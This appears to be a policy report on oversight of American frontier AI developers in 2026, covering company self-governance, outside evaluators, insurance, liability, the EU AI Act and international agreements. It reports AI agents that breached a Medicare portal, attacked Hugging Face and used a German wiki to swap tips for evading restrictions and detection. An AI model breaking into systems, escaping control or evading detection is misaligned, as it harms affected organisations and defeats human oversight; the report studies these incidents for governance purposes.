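By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported that month in "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents". No American law clearly required it to publish them. Other developers can learn from such cases, but OpenAI risked bad press and perhaps lawsuits by publishing them.

OpenAI was less candid with the Australian government. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's November article "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach".

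A public list in October doesn't make up for leaving the owner of a breached system unaware for three months. During that time, the intruder's route in may still be open, and officials can't check what happened to patients' data or warn anyone.

Another case became public only because outsiders found it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that OpenAI had kept quiet about agents that took over a German programming wiki before the attack on Hugging Face. The agents made more than 15,000 edits and used the site as a message board to swap tips for evading restrictions and detection.

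The published list also seems short. Its nineteen cases are less than a quarter of the losses of control that OpenAI admitted to California's attorney general. The two counts may use different definitions, though, and many of the other cases may never have left OpenAI's own systems. Readers can't tell which cases are missing or why. OpenAI was fairly candid about the incidents it described, but it decided which ones to describe, when to describe them, and whom to tell first.

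### The case for leaving it to the companies

Developers know their models best because their staff see a model during training, months before anyone else can use it, and have the records of what it did. An inspector who arrives at release sees only the finished model. Amodei argues that evaluators should study the training process as well as completed models. Evaluators can study training only if the company cooperates.

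Companies can also act quickly. Anthropic published five versions of its RSP between February and July 2026, while Congress passed no frontier AI law. Some revisions made the policy stricter. In April, for example, the company gave its outside trust the power to request an external review of its risk reports.

Amodei's main argument is that reputation can drive a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. Safety frameworks spread from one company to twelve in under three years, which fits this account, although the Seoul promises and new laws also contributed.

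Employees can also embarrass their own company. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote publicly that neither company was "acting responsibly". Several current Anthropic employees supported him. Days later, Amodei published his first proposal for slowing down. There is no evidence that the resignation led to the proposal, but AI companies compete hard for researchers and can't easily ignore them.

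### When restraint holds

The most serious objection to self-governance is competition. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

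The table illustrates the problem with two developers, A and B, who each choose whether to slow down for safety or to race. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's. The numbers are invented, and at first only their order matters.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and good intentions on one side don't solve it.

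Restraint can still hold if something changes the numbers:

- **Racing becomes costly.** Suppose a developer that races loses 2 points through fines, lawsuits or the departure of its best researchers. A would then get 2 instead of 4 by racing against a careful rival, and −1 instead of 1 by racing against another racer. Slowing down is now better in both cases. Any cost above 1 point has this effect, and a smaller one changes nothing.
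- **Racing becomes frightening.** If A thinks that racing ahead could cause a disaster that would ruin A too, it might value winning at 2.5 instead of 4. A now prefers to slow down if B does, but still prefers to race if B races. If B feels the same way, a conditional promise can work, as long as each can see what the other is doing.
- **The choice comes up again and again.** A developer that races today gains 1 point, but loses 2 in every later round if its rival stops cooperating. That is a bad trade unless racing wins a lead so large that no later round matters.

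Anthropic's policy on competitors fits the second case. Anthropic promises to require a strong safety argument, and to delay as long as necessary, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon. It also says it often won't know enough about its rivals to tell whether such a promise applies. This supports Amodei's proposal to put independent evaluators inside every frontier company, because they could tell each developer whether the others were keeping their promises.

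The third case gets weaker as AI takes over AI research. If the winner of one round can use its model to pull permanently ahead, fear of retaliation in the next round won't restrain it. Amodei thinks this process has already begun. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gives it and the Hugging Face attack as his two reasons for slowing down.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to that essay. Karpf still objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreed slowdown would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead, which doesn't make the proposal wrong but is a reason to have someone else write the terms.

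Companies also judge their own compliance and can change the rules. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its next security standard to a model, the company excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that the standard had to stop. Both changes may have been sensible, but a company that is about to miss its own target can also find a sensible reason to change it, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether that reason is the real one.

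### What the industry's own forum can do

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum, a nonprofit funded by its members, publishes advice on testing and safety frameworks. In 2025, its members signed an agreement to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models.

The forum is well placed to pass on warnings. If one company finds a trick that gets past its filters for biological weapons, the others probably need to know within days, and they may trust a private channel more than a government office. But the forum has no power to inspect or punish its members.

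Companies also can't easily organize a slowdown among themselves. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, which is meant to stop companies from limiting supply together. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A president or Congress could therefore strengthen self-governance by clarifying which safety agreements are legal.

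### Evaluators inside the company

By late 2026, independent evaluators had more access than ever before. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, had begun working inside the company. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove information in certain categories, such as customer data or details of how its models work. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

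In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and interpretation. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

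This work is useful because a reader of the company's own report could not have known how far to trust it. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. That is a fair concern, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgment instead of checking it.

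Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

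The two negative findings suggest that METR is willing to displease Anthropic, so Gyges seems too pessimistic about METR's candor. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. The examiners' regulator can also order the bank to fix the problems they find, while METR can only publish its findings.

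Coverage is uneven too. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm that was already its business partner. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but each company still chooses the evaluator and the terms. Under its RSP, Anthropic must get an external review of a risk report if its outside trust asks for one, or if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. Otherwise, the policy says only that Anthropic will work toward making outside reviews a regular practice.

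Good evaluation is also expensive. OpenAI could easily pay the $400,000 computing bill for METR's Hugging Face inquiry, but that is a lot for a nonprofit, so the evaluators depend on the developers for money as well as access.

### Turning evaluation into an audit

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to help create an AI auditing profession. AVERI works on standards and does not audit companies itself, so it has less reason to please developers.

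AVERI proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. The lowest is close to current practice, in which outsiders run limited tests on particular models. At the highest, auditors would check a developer so thoroughly that rival countries could rely on the result in a treaty. A common scale would let a customer or an insurer compare two audits, which is difficult when each evaluator negotiates its own access. Illinois will need a similar scale by 2028, when its audit requirement begins. For now, AVERI's levels are voluntary, and a developer can decline a demanding audit without giving a reason.

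### Will insurers set the price of risk?

Insurers have often made companies safer without help from the law. A factory with sprinklers pays less for fire insurance, and an insurer may refuse to cover one without them. An insurer could treat AI developers the same way, offering a lower premium to a company with good audit results and secure model weights. The developer would then have a financial reason to be careful even without government oversight.

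Relying on insurance works when insurers can estimate the risk. They have records of thousands of factory fires but none of an AI catastrophe. One faulty model could also cause losses for many customers on the same day, while fires in different cities mostly happen independently. Insurers have responded by becoming less willing to cover AI. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

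The amounts of insurance available are also small. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged coverage of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in property damage that is the threshold for a catastrophic event under state laws. Insurance may improve how companies handle ordinary failures, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files, well before it has much effect on catastrophic risk.

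### Lawsuits after the harm

A person harmed by an AI system can sue its developer for negligence. They usually have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A published safety framework can help their case, because a company that skipped a test it had described as essential will find it hard to argue that the omission was reasonable.

Lawsuits can change companies' behavior quickly when there is an identifiable victim. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The company announced parental controls within weeks, though it was also under pressure from the press and officials.

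Catastrophic risks are harder to deter in this way. Suppose a company worth $100 billion releases a model that causes $500 billion in damage. Even if the company loses everything, $400 billion goes unpaid, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to avoid that part of the damage. Damage on this scale is plausible by the industry's own estimates. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over much of the internet and doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

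A near miss creates little liability, because courts mostly compensate people for harm that has happened. A developer that loses control of its agents without hurting anyone may owe nothing.

Amodei wants Congress to add regulation without changing liability law, so that a company could still be liable even if it complied with every rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him rejecting the view that liability alone is enough, and agrees with him. Amodei also wants a law requiring every frontier company to assess its risks, admit evaluators and accept outside testing, and he thinks the government should be able to block a dangerous model. In terms of the payoff table, he is asking for a rule that would lower the payoff from racing for his rivals as well as for Anthropic.

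## Can foreign and international rules bind American developers?

A foreign country's law can bind an American developer that wants customers there. The European Union has the strongest such law for frontier models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of these models and take the models off the European market. Agreements between governments on frontier AI are much weaker because none carries a penalty. Foreign testing institutes can learn a lot about American models, but only while developers give them access and the US government doesn't forbid it.

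Whether a foreign rule binds American developers depends largely on whether they serve that country's market. In China, developers must register any public chatbot that could sway opinion and pass a security assessment before release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). No American state has a release rule as strict on paper, but China's rule doesn't bind OpenAI or Anthropic because they don't offer their models there.

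### What the EU requires

Much of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates particular uses of AI, such as hiring. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold, and the Act has no revenue test.

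The developer of such a model has to:

- test it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
- protect the model against theft and cyberattack

The Act states these duties in a few lines, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that spells them out, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the Code singles out four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before selling a model, a signatory writes a safety framework with risk tiers based on what models can do. At least one tier must describe abilities that no current model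 has, and the company must estimate when its models might gain them.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, though it still has to obey the Act. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

| | European Union | California SB 53 |
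|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Serious cyberattack that injures nobody | Report within five days, under the Code | No report, as state officials interpret the law |
| Official inspection | Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model | None |
| Power to remove a model | Yes, from the EU market | None |
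| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

The duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package to simplify its digital rules, which would postpone the requirements for high-risk uses of AI. The package did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on schedule. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

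### The first case against American developers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. He describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and says it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

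OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests, after their agents had broken into outside organizations, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the office was asking about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

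The Commission can fine a company just for ignoring such a request or answering it misleadingly. If OpenAI did answer the California attorney general's subpoenas with blog posts, the Commission has a better tool for getting information than he does.

It is less clear whether the Act covers the break-ins themselves. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told Constantin that this exemption covers testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. The exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", so the Commission could argue that it stopped applying once the agents reached the open internet. But the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer sets up to collect data, which does not fit an accident well.

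The lawyers may well be right about the attack. If so, EU law has a gap much like California's, and the Commission would do better to focus on the models that OpenAI sells. OpenAI has to manage those models' systemic risks and keep the models secure, and a laboratory that repeatedly loses control of its agents may have trouble showing that it can do either.

As far as is publicly known, these requests had not led to any fine or market restriction by early December. The AI Office is also short of technical staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July.

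### When a European rule reaches Americans

Companies often apply a European rule everywhere because one product is cheaper to make than two, which is also why they apply state rules nationwide. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It is strongest for rules about how a developer trains and tests a model, since Europeans and Americans usually get the same model. Rules about the service around the model are less likely to spread this way, because companies can tell roughly which country a user is in and switch a feature on or off there.

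Suppose a developer expects to earn $1 billion a year in Europe from a new model. If the EU requires a test that costs $20 million, the developer will run it, and Americans will get a better-tested model too. If the EU requires a safeguard that would cost $3 billion in lost sales when applied worldwide, the developer will add it only for European users, or leave Europe if it can't limit the safeguard to them.

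OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, seems to be a case of a European rule spreading. It covers the same four dangers as the EU Code, including manipulation. California's law doesn't mention manipulation, and OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own list a year earlier, so the Code is the most likely source. The framework covers models that Americans use, and it made a category written in Brussels enforceable by a California official. The Midas Project relied on the framework for its complaint in California.

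In 2024, Meta withheld its image-capable Llama models from the EU, blaming the unpredictability of European regulators, and wrote a license that gave people and companies based there no right to use them. OpenAI changed its product instead. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, then restored it with an age check for Italian users and a form that Europeans could use to keep their data out of training.

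Both disputes were mainly about privacy. No developer is widely known to have kept a model out of Europe because of the duties on systemic risk. That could change if the Commission asks for more than documents and tests. An order to fix a model before selling it might delay a launch by months, and the developer could release the model elsewhere in the meantime.

### What governments have agreed so far

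International agreements on frontier AI have mostly produced promises, and the US position has changed with the president and the partner.

| Agreement | US position | Deadline or penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments by companies, May 2024 | Supported under Biden | Frameworks due by February 2025; no penalty |
| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | Refused to sign | None |
| Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed it, but rejected global governance of AI | None |
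| Paris Call, November 2026 | Treasury secretary took part; no signature | None |
| UN framework, proposed November 2026 | No known support | Text wanted within a year |
| US-China channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | Proposed it | None |

In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and say which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. CSIS counts 20 signatories, but GovAI found only twelve companies anywhere with such a framework in early 2026, so at least eight signatories had not kept their promise to publish one. In February 2026, Anthropic also backed away from the promise not to develop or release overly risky models by dropping its commitment to pause. Nothing in the Seoul text gave anyone a way to stop it.

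Seoul still had an effect, because governments later put its central idea, the safety framework, into law. All nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes that CSIS compared include one, and in California a company can now face a fine for not following its own.

The next two summits, the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, gave safety less attention. CSIS describes a shift toward investment, adoption and national sovereignty. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance told other leaders that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. In Delhi, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI, though the United States did endorse the summit's voluntary declaration.

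### The Paris Call

Safety returned to the agenda after the hacking incidents of summer 2026. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree on the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Élysée published.

The list of signers of the Paris declaration changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. China, Google and Meta did not sign. The United States did not sign either, although Treasury Secretary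 Scott Bessent joined the discussion, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Some of the promises go further than American law. Developers agreed to build ways to shut down their models, including models still in training or used only inside the company. Signers also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a common format and to share warnings about serious incidents. If companies had shared such warnings earlier in the year, Australia might not have waited three months to hear about the Medicare breach.

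The declaration sets no dates, though, and no common limit on risk. Developers support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognize. For an American developer, that authority is the federal government, which has published no such standard. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, which seems fair. It would most likely gain some the way the Seoul commitments did, through state law. If OpenAI or Anthropic wrote the shutdown promise into its SB 53 framework, California could enforce it.

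### The United Nations

At the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a more ambitious proposal, urging countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

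Guterres had already said in September that voluntary pauses by companies would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). A body that could inspect laboratories in several countries would make such pauses easier to verify.

The UN is a long way from having one. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that countries should build on two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI governance (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). These bodies can inform and persuade but cannot inspect companies. The United States was one of only two countries to vote against the panel's members in February 2026, and it has a veto in the Security Council. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will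 have to meet his deadline.

Even a finished treaty might not bind American developers. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in 2024 but has not ratified it. Two thirds of the senators voting must consent to a formal treaty before the United States can ratify it.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The administration has been more willing to talk to China one-on-one. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed that the two governments tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He described this as a communication channel rather than a treaty, and American negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

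*China and the US agree* (Wu, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the channel at their Washington summit days later, along with a dialogue on AI risks and benefits. The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called it AI, according to announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither quoted announcement defines an incident, which matters much more than the difference in names because each government will be tempted to decide that an embarrassing incident doesn't count.

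Bessent expected the next meeting, planned for Shenzhen in mid-November, to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them (ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and he called for leaving AI "exactly where it is" (quoted in Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026)).

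The channel imposes no duty on companies, but it could create a reason to impose one. If an American developer's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, Washington could warn Beijing only if it knew about the break-in, and no federal law clearly requires the developer to report it to Washington. A president who wants China to report its accidents promptly may first need incident reports from American companies.

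### Shared science and testing

Governments can also cooperate on research without agreeing on any rules. The best-known product is the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which reviews the evidence on what AI models can do and how they might cause harm. It avoids recommending particular policies, which makes it easier for rival governments to use. According to Time magazine, the United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second, published in February 2026. The report can be useful without American backing, but its writers depend heavily on what American companies choose to publish.

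National testing institutes also work together through a network that ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan, launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The network has no authority over developers, but its members have run joint tests to find out why two institutes can get different results from the same model, for example when they test it in different languages. The members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which drops "safety", as the American institute's new name also does. The Government of the Netherlands lists the network in the Paris text as a way to make results comparable across countries.

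Britain's AI Security Institute matters most to American companies. It has more than 100 technical staff and tests models by agreement with their developers. In late 2024 it worked with its American counterpart to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In 2025 its testers found ways around the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's products, and OpenAI fixed several of them. Companies have good reason to agree to testing because they get free help from experts who can work with British security agencies.

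That access depends on American law as well as on the company. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic covered all foreign persons, including British government testers. Without a license, the testers would have lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 until Commerce eased the controls.

The voluntary framework could have a similar effect less visibly. If the British institute had to wait for American testers to finish their review, it would have less time to find problems before the launch. No public account describes what the framework says about foreign testers. Because the framework is voluntary, a developer could still invite them earlier, though after what happened to Anthropic it would probably ask the US government first.

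### If Washington objects

The administration can pressure foreign regulators. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules hurt American technology companies. That December, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the United States. The administration could use either measure the same way in a dispute over the AI Act, though neither concerned frontier AI.

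Export controls would be more direct. An EU inspector is a foreign person too, so under an order like the June letter, a developer would need an American license to let one test its model. The Commerce Department could punish the developer for allowing the test without a license, and the Commission could fine it for refusing. The two sets of rules have not yet conflicted, because Commerce lifted its controls a month before the Commission's powers began. A developer facing both would most likely withdraw the model from Europe.

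Of the five tasks of oversight, setting standards is the one foreign bodies can do best over American objections. The EU can define a risk tier without anyone's permission, and developers may adopt its definition worldwide because using a single definition is simpler. The European Commission can also see what developers do by demanding documents as a condition of doing business in Europe. The US government could block the release of some of these documents as controlled technology, but would find it hard to justify withholding a company's safety procedures from an ally.

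Verification is much easier to obstruct. A closed model runs on servers that its developer controls, and the developer must obey American law. Open models are an exception because once the weights are public, testers in London or Brussels can download them and run any tests they like.

The EU can order corrections only for its own market. It could make OpenAI withdraw a model from Europe, but it couldn't stop Americans from using the model or halt a training run in Texas. American courts also generally refuse to collect another government's fines, so the Commission would have to rely on the money a company keeps in Europe and its wish to keep selling there. These still give the largest developers a strong incentive to comply.

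In an emergency, a foreign government can disconnect its own systems, investigate the damage and warn its neighbors. But it would usually need the developer's records, possibly within hours, to find out which model was responsible and whether it is still running. The Commission's formal requests are too slow for that. An alert channel would be faster, but only if the US government or the company decided to use it.

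## How might oversight develop from 2027 to 2029?

Through the end of 2028, American AI developers will probably answer to several overseers at once. States will require disclosure, the president will be able to stop a model at short notice, and Congress will be trying to replace much of this oversight with one law. A federal law would change oversight the most, and its chances of passing depend heavily on President Trump, who can veto it.

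### What forecasters have predicted

Few people have published forecasts on this subject, and most of the numbers are old. In January 2025, the forecast for *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation*, a question on the prediction site Metaculus, was 65 percent, based on 25 forecasters and a deadline at the end of that year. The final forecast on a similar question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative was 1 percent, and no such law passed. Wording may explain part of the gap. RAND's question required a law that substantively regulates AI, and its notes excluded the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law against publishing intimate images without consent. A looser question might have counted that law.

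The Manifold market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, where people bet play money, put the chance of passage at 38 percent in November 2025 and 24 percent by March 2026. Very few people traded, so neither number is strong evidence.

In November 2025, 72 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that the United States government would have a formal veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028 at 10 percent (*Will the United States government have formal veto power*, 2025). That estimate is probably too low now, because the Commerce Department has since made Anthropic withdraw two models and Democrats have won Congress.

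Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, makes the boldest recent forecast, though without a numerical estimate. He expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Trump might sign it because the president hates losing and AI companies are softening their opposition. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to make a lighter law more likely.

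Congress has perhaps a 70 percent chance of sending Trump a frontier AI bill by the end of 2028, and such a bill would have perhaps an even chance of becoming law. These are rough judgments, not published forecasts, and together they put the chance of a law at about 35 percent (0.7 × 0.5). Raising the first number to 90 percent gives only 45 percent, so even someone who shares Hashim's confidence in Congress should be unsure whether a bill will become law.

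Scenario exercises have mostly addressed other questions. RAND ran 26 games on how to cope if advanced AI badly disrupted the economy (Sytsma, 2026, *Infinite Potential*). In July 2026, the British government's science office published five AI futures so that officials could test a policy against each one (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). Neither exercise covered who should oversee American developers, but the British method suits that question well.

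### The state-led path

Most of the conditions for this path already exist. Three states have frontier laws, Illinois audits begin in 2028, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office in California in January. In this scenario, Congress passes nothing, California turns the November recommendations of Newsom's experts into law during 2027, New York sets minimum standards for safety frameworks, and developers follow the strictest rule everywhere.

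States have legislated without Congress before. In 2002, California passed the first state law on notifying people of data breaches, and by 2018 every state had one. Congress still hasn't passed a general data breach notification law.

The main weakness of state oversight is the states' limited capacity. Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework, and that the law gives the state no realistic way to demand more. He also doubts that Illinois could run a complex audit program for out-of-state technology companies. Minimum standards would fix the problem of bare-bones frameworks, but enforcing them would strain the states' capacity further.

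BISI's *US AI Framework and the Politics of Deregulation*, a British forecast from spring 2026, said continued state action was "highly likely" to keep the rules fragmented. A 2026 commentary in Fortune viewed the same trend more favorably, arguing that states increasingly set the national standard. Some safety groups want states to keep that role. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told the Washington Examiner that "the states should continue to lead".

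### The executive path

In this scenario, Congress deadlocks or Trump vetoes its bill, while more models reach the secret threshold for hacking ability that brings them under the voluntary framework. Companies submit their models because they remember what happened to Anthropic. When a company refuses a request, the Commerce Department sends another export-control letter. After a few of these cases, everyone treats federal approval as part of launching a model.

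Bullock expects something like this by default, though he doesn't want it. The administration has been more comfortable with it than with legislation. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump in September as still opposed to regulation.

The path's main weakness is its doubtful legal basis, and from January it will also have more opponents in Washington. Franzen (2026) noted in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats will be able to investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees. A committee could subpoena the unpublished framework, which might make the reviews fairer but wouldn't give them a basis in statute.

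### The statute path with a federal ceiling

The FRONTIER Act expires with the current Congress, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In the most likely version of this path, Senate Republicans and Trump insist on a national standard, Democrats accept limits on state law in exchange for audits and emergency powers, and leaders attach the compromise to the annual defense bill in December 2027.

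If the Commerce Department then had 180 days to write its first rules, as in the July bill, they would be due in late June 2028. Auditors would still need licenses after that, so many developers might not complete a federal audit before 2029. Illinois would already have lost the right to require its own audits, unless Congress kept state duties in force until the federal ones began.

Effective oversight depends on a Commerce Department that wants to use its new powers. The law must also specify what happens after a bad audit. Bullock found that the June draft clearly penalized developers for failing to hire an auditor, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's recommendations.

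Republican sponsors Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin want uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). WLF (2026), a legal group that supports preemption, sees a less overt way to achieve it in a bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell. The bill would put CAISI, the federal testing center, into law and have it help agencies develop voluntary best practices. WLF argues that this would let agencies occupy the whole field and displace state laws by implication. That seems optimistic, since voluntary practices don't require anyone to comply.

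### The statute path with a federal floor

On 19 November 2026, a bipartisan group of three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would set federal minimum standards for AI safety. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports and let the government stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Celeste Maloy, the Republican in the group, represents Utah, where the White House helped stop a frontier AI bill earlier in the year. She wants to leave room for Utah's own safeguards.

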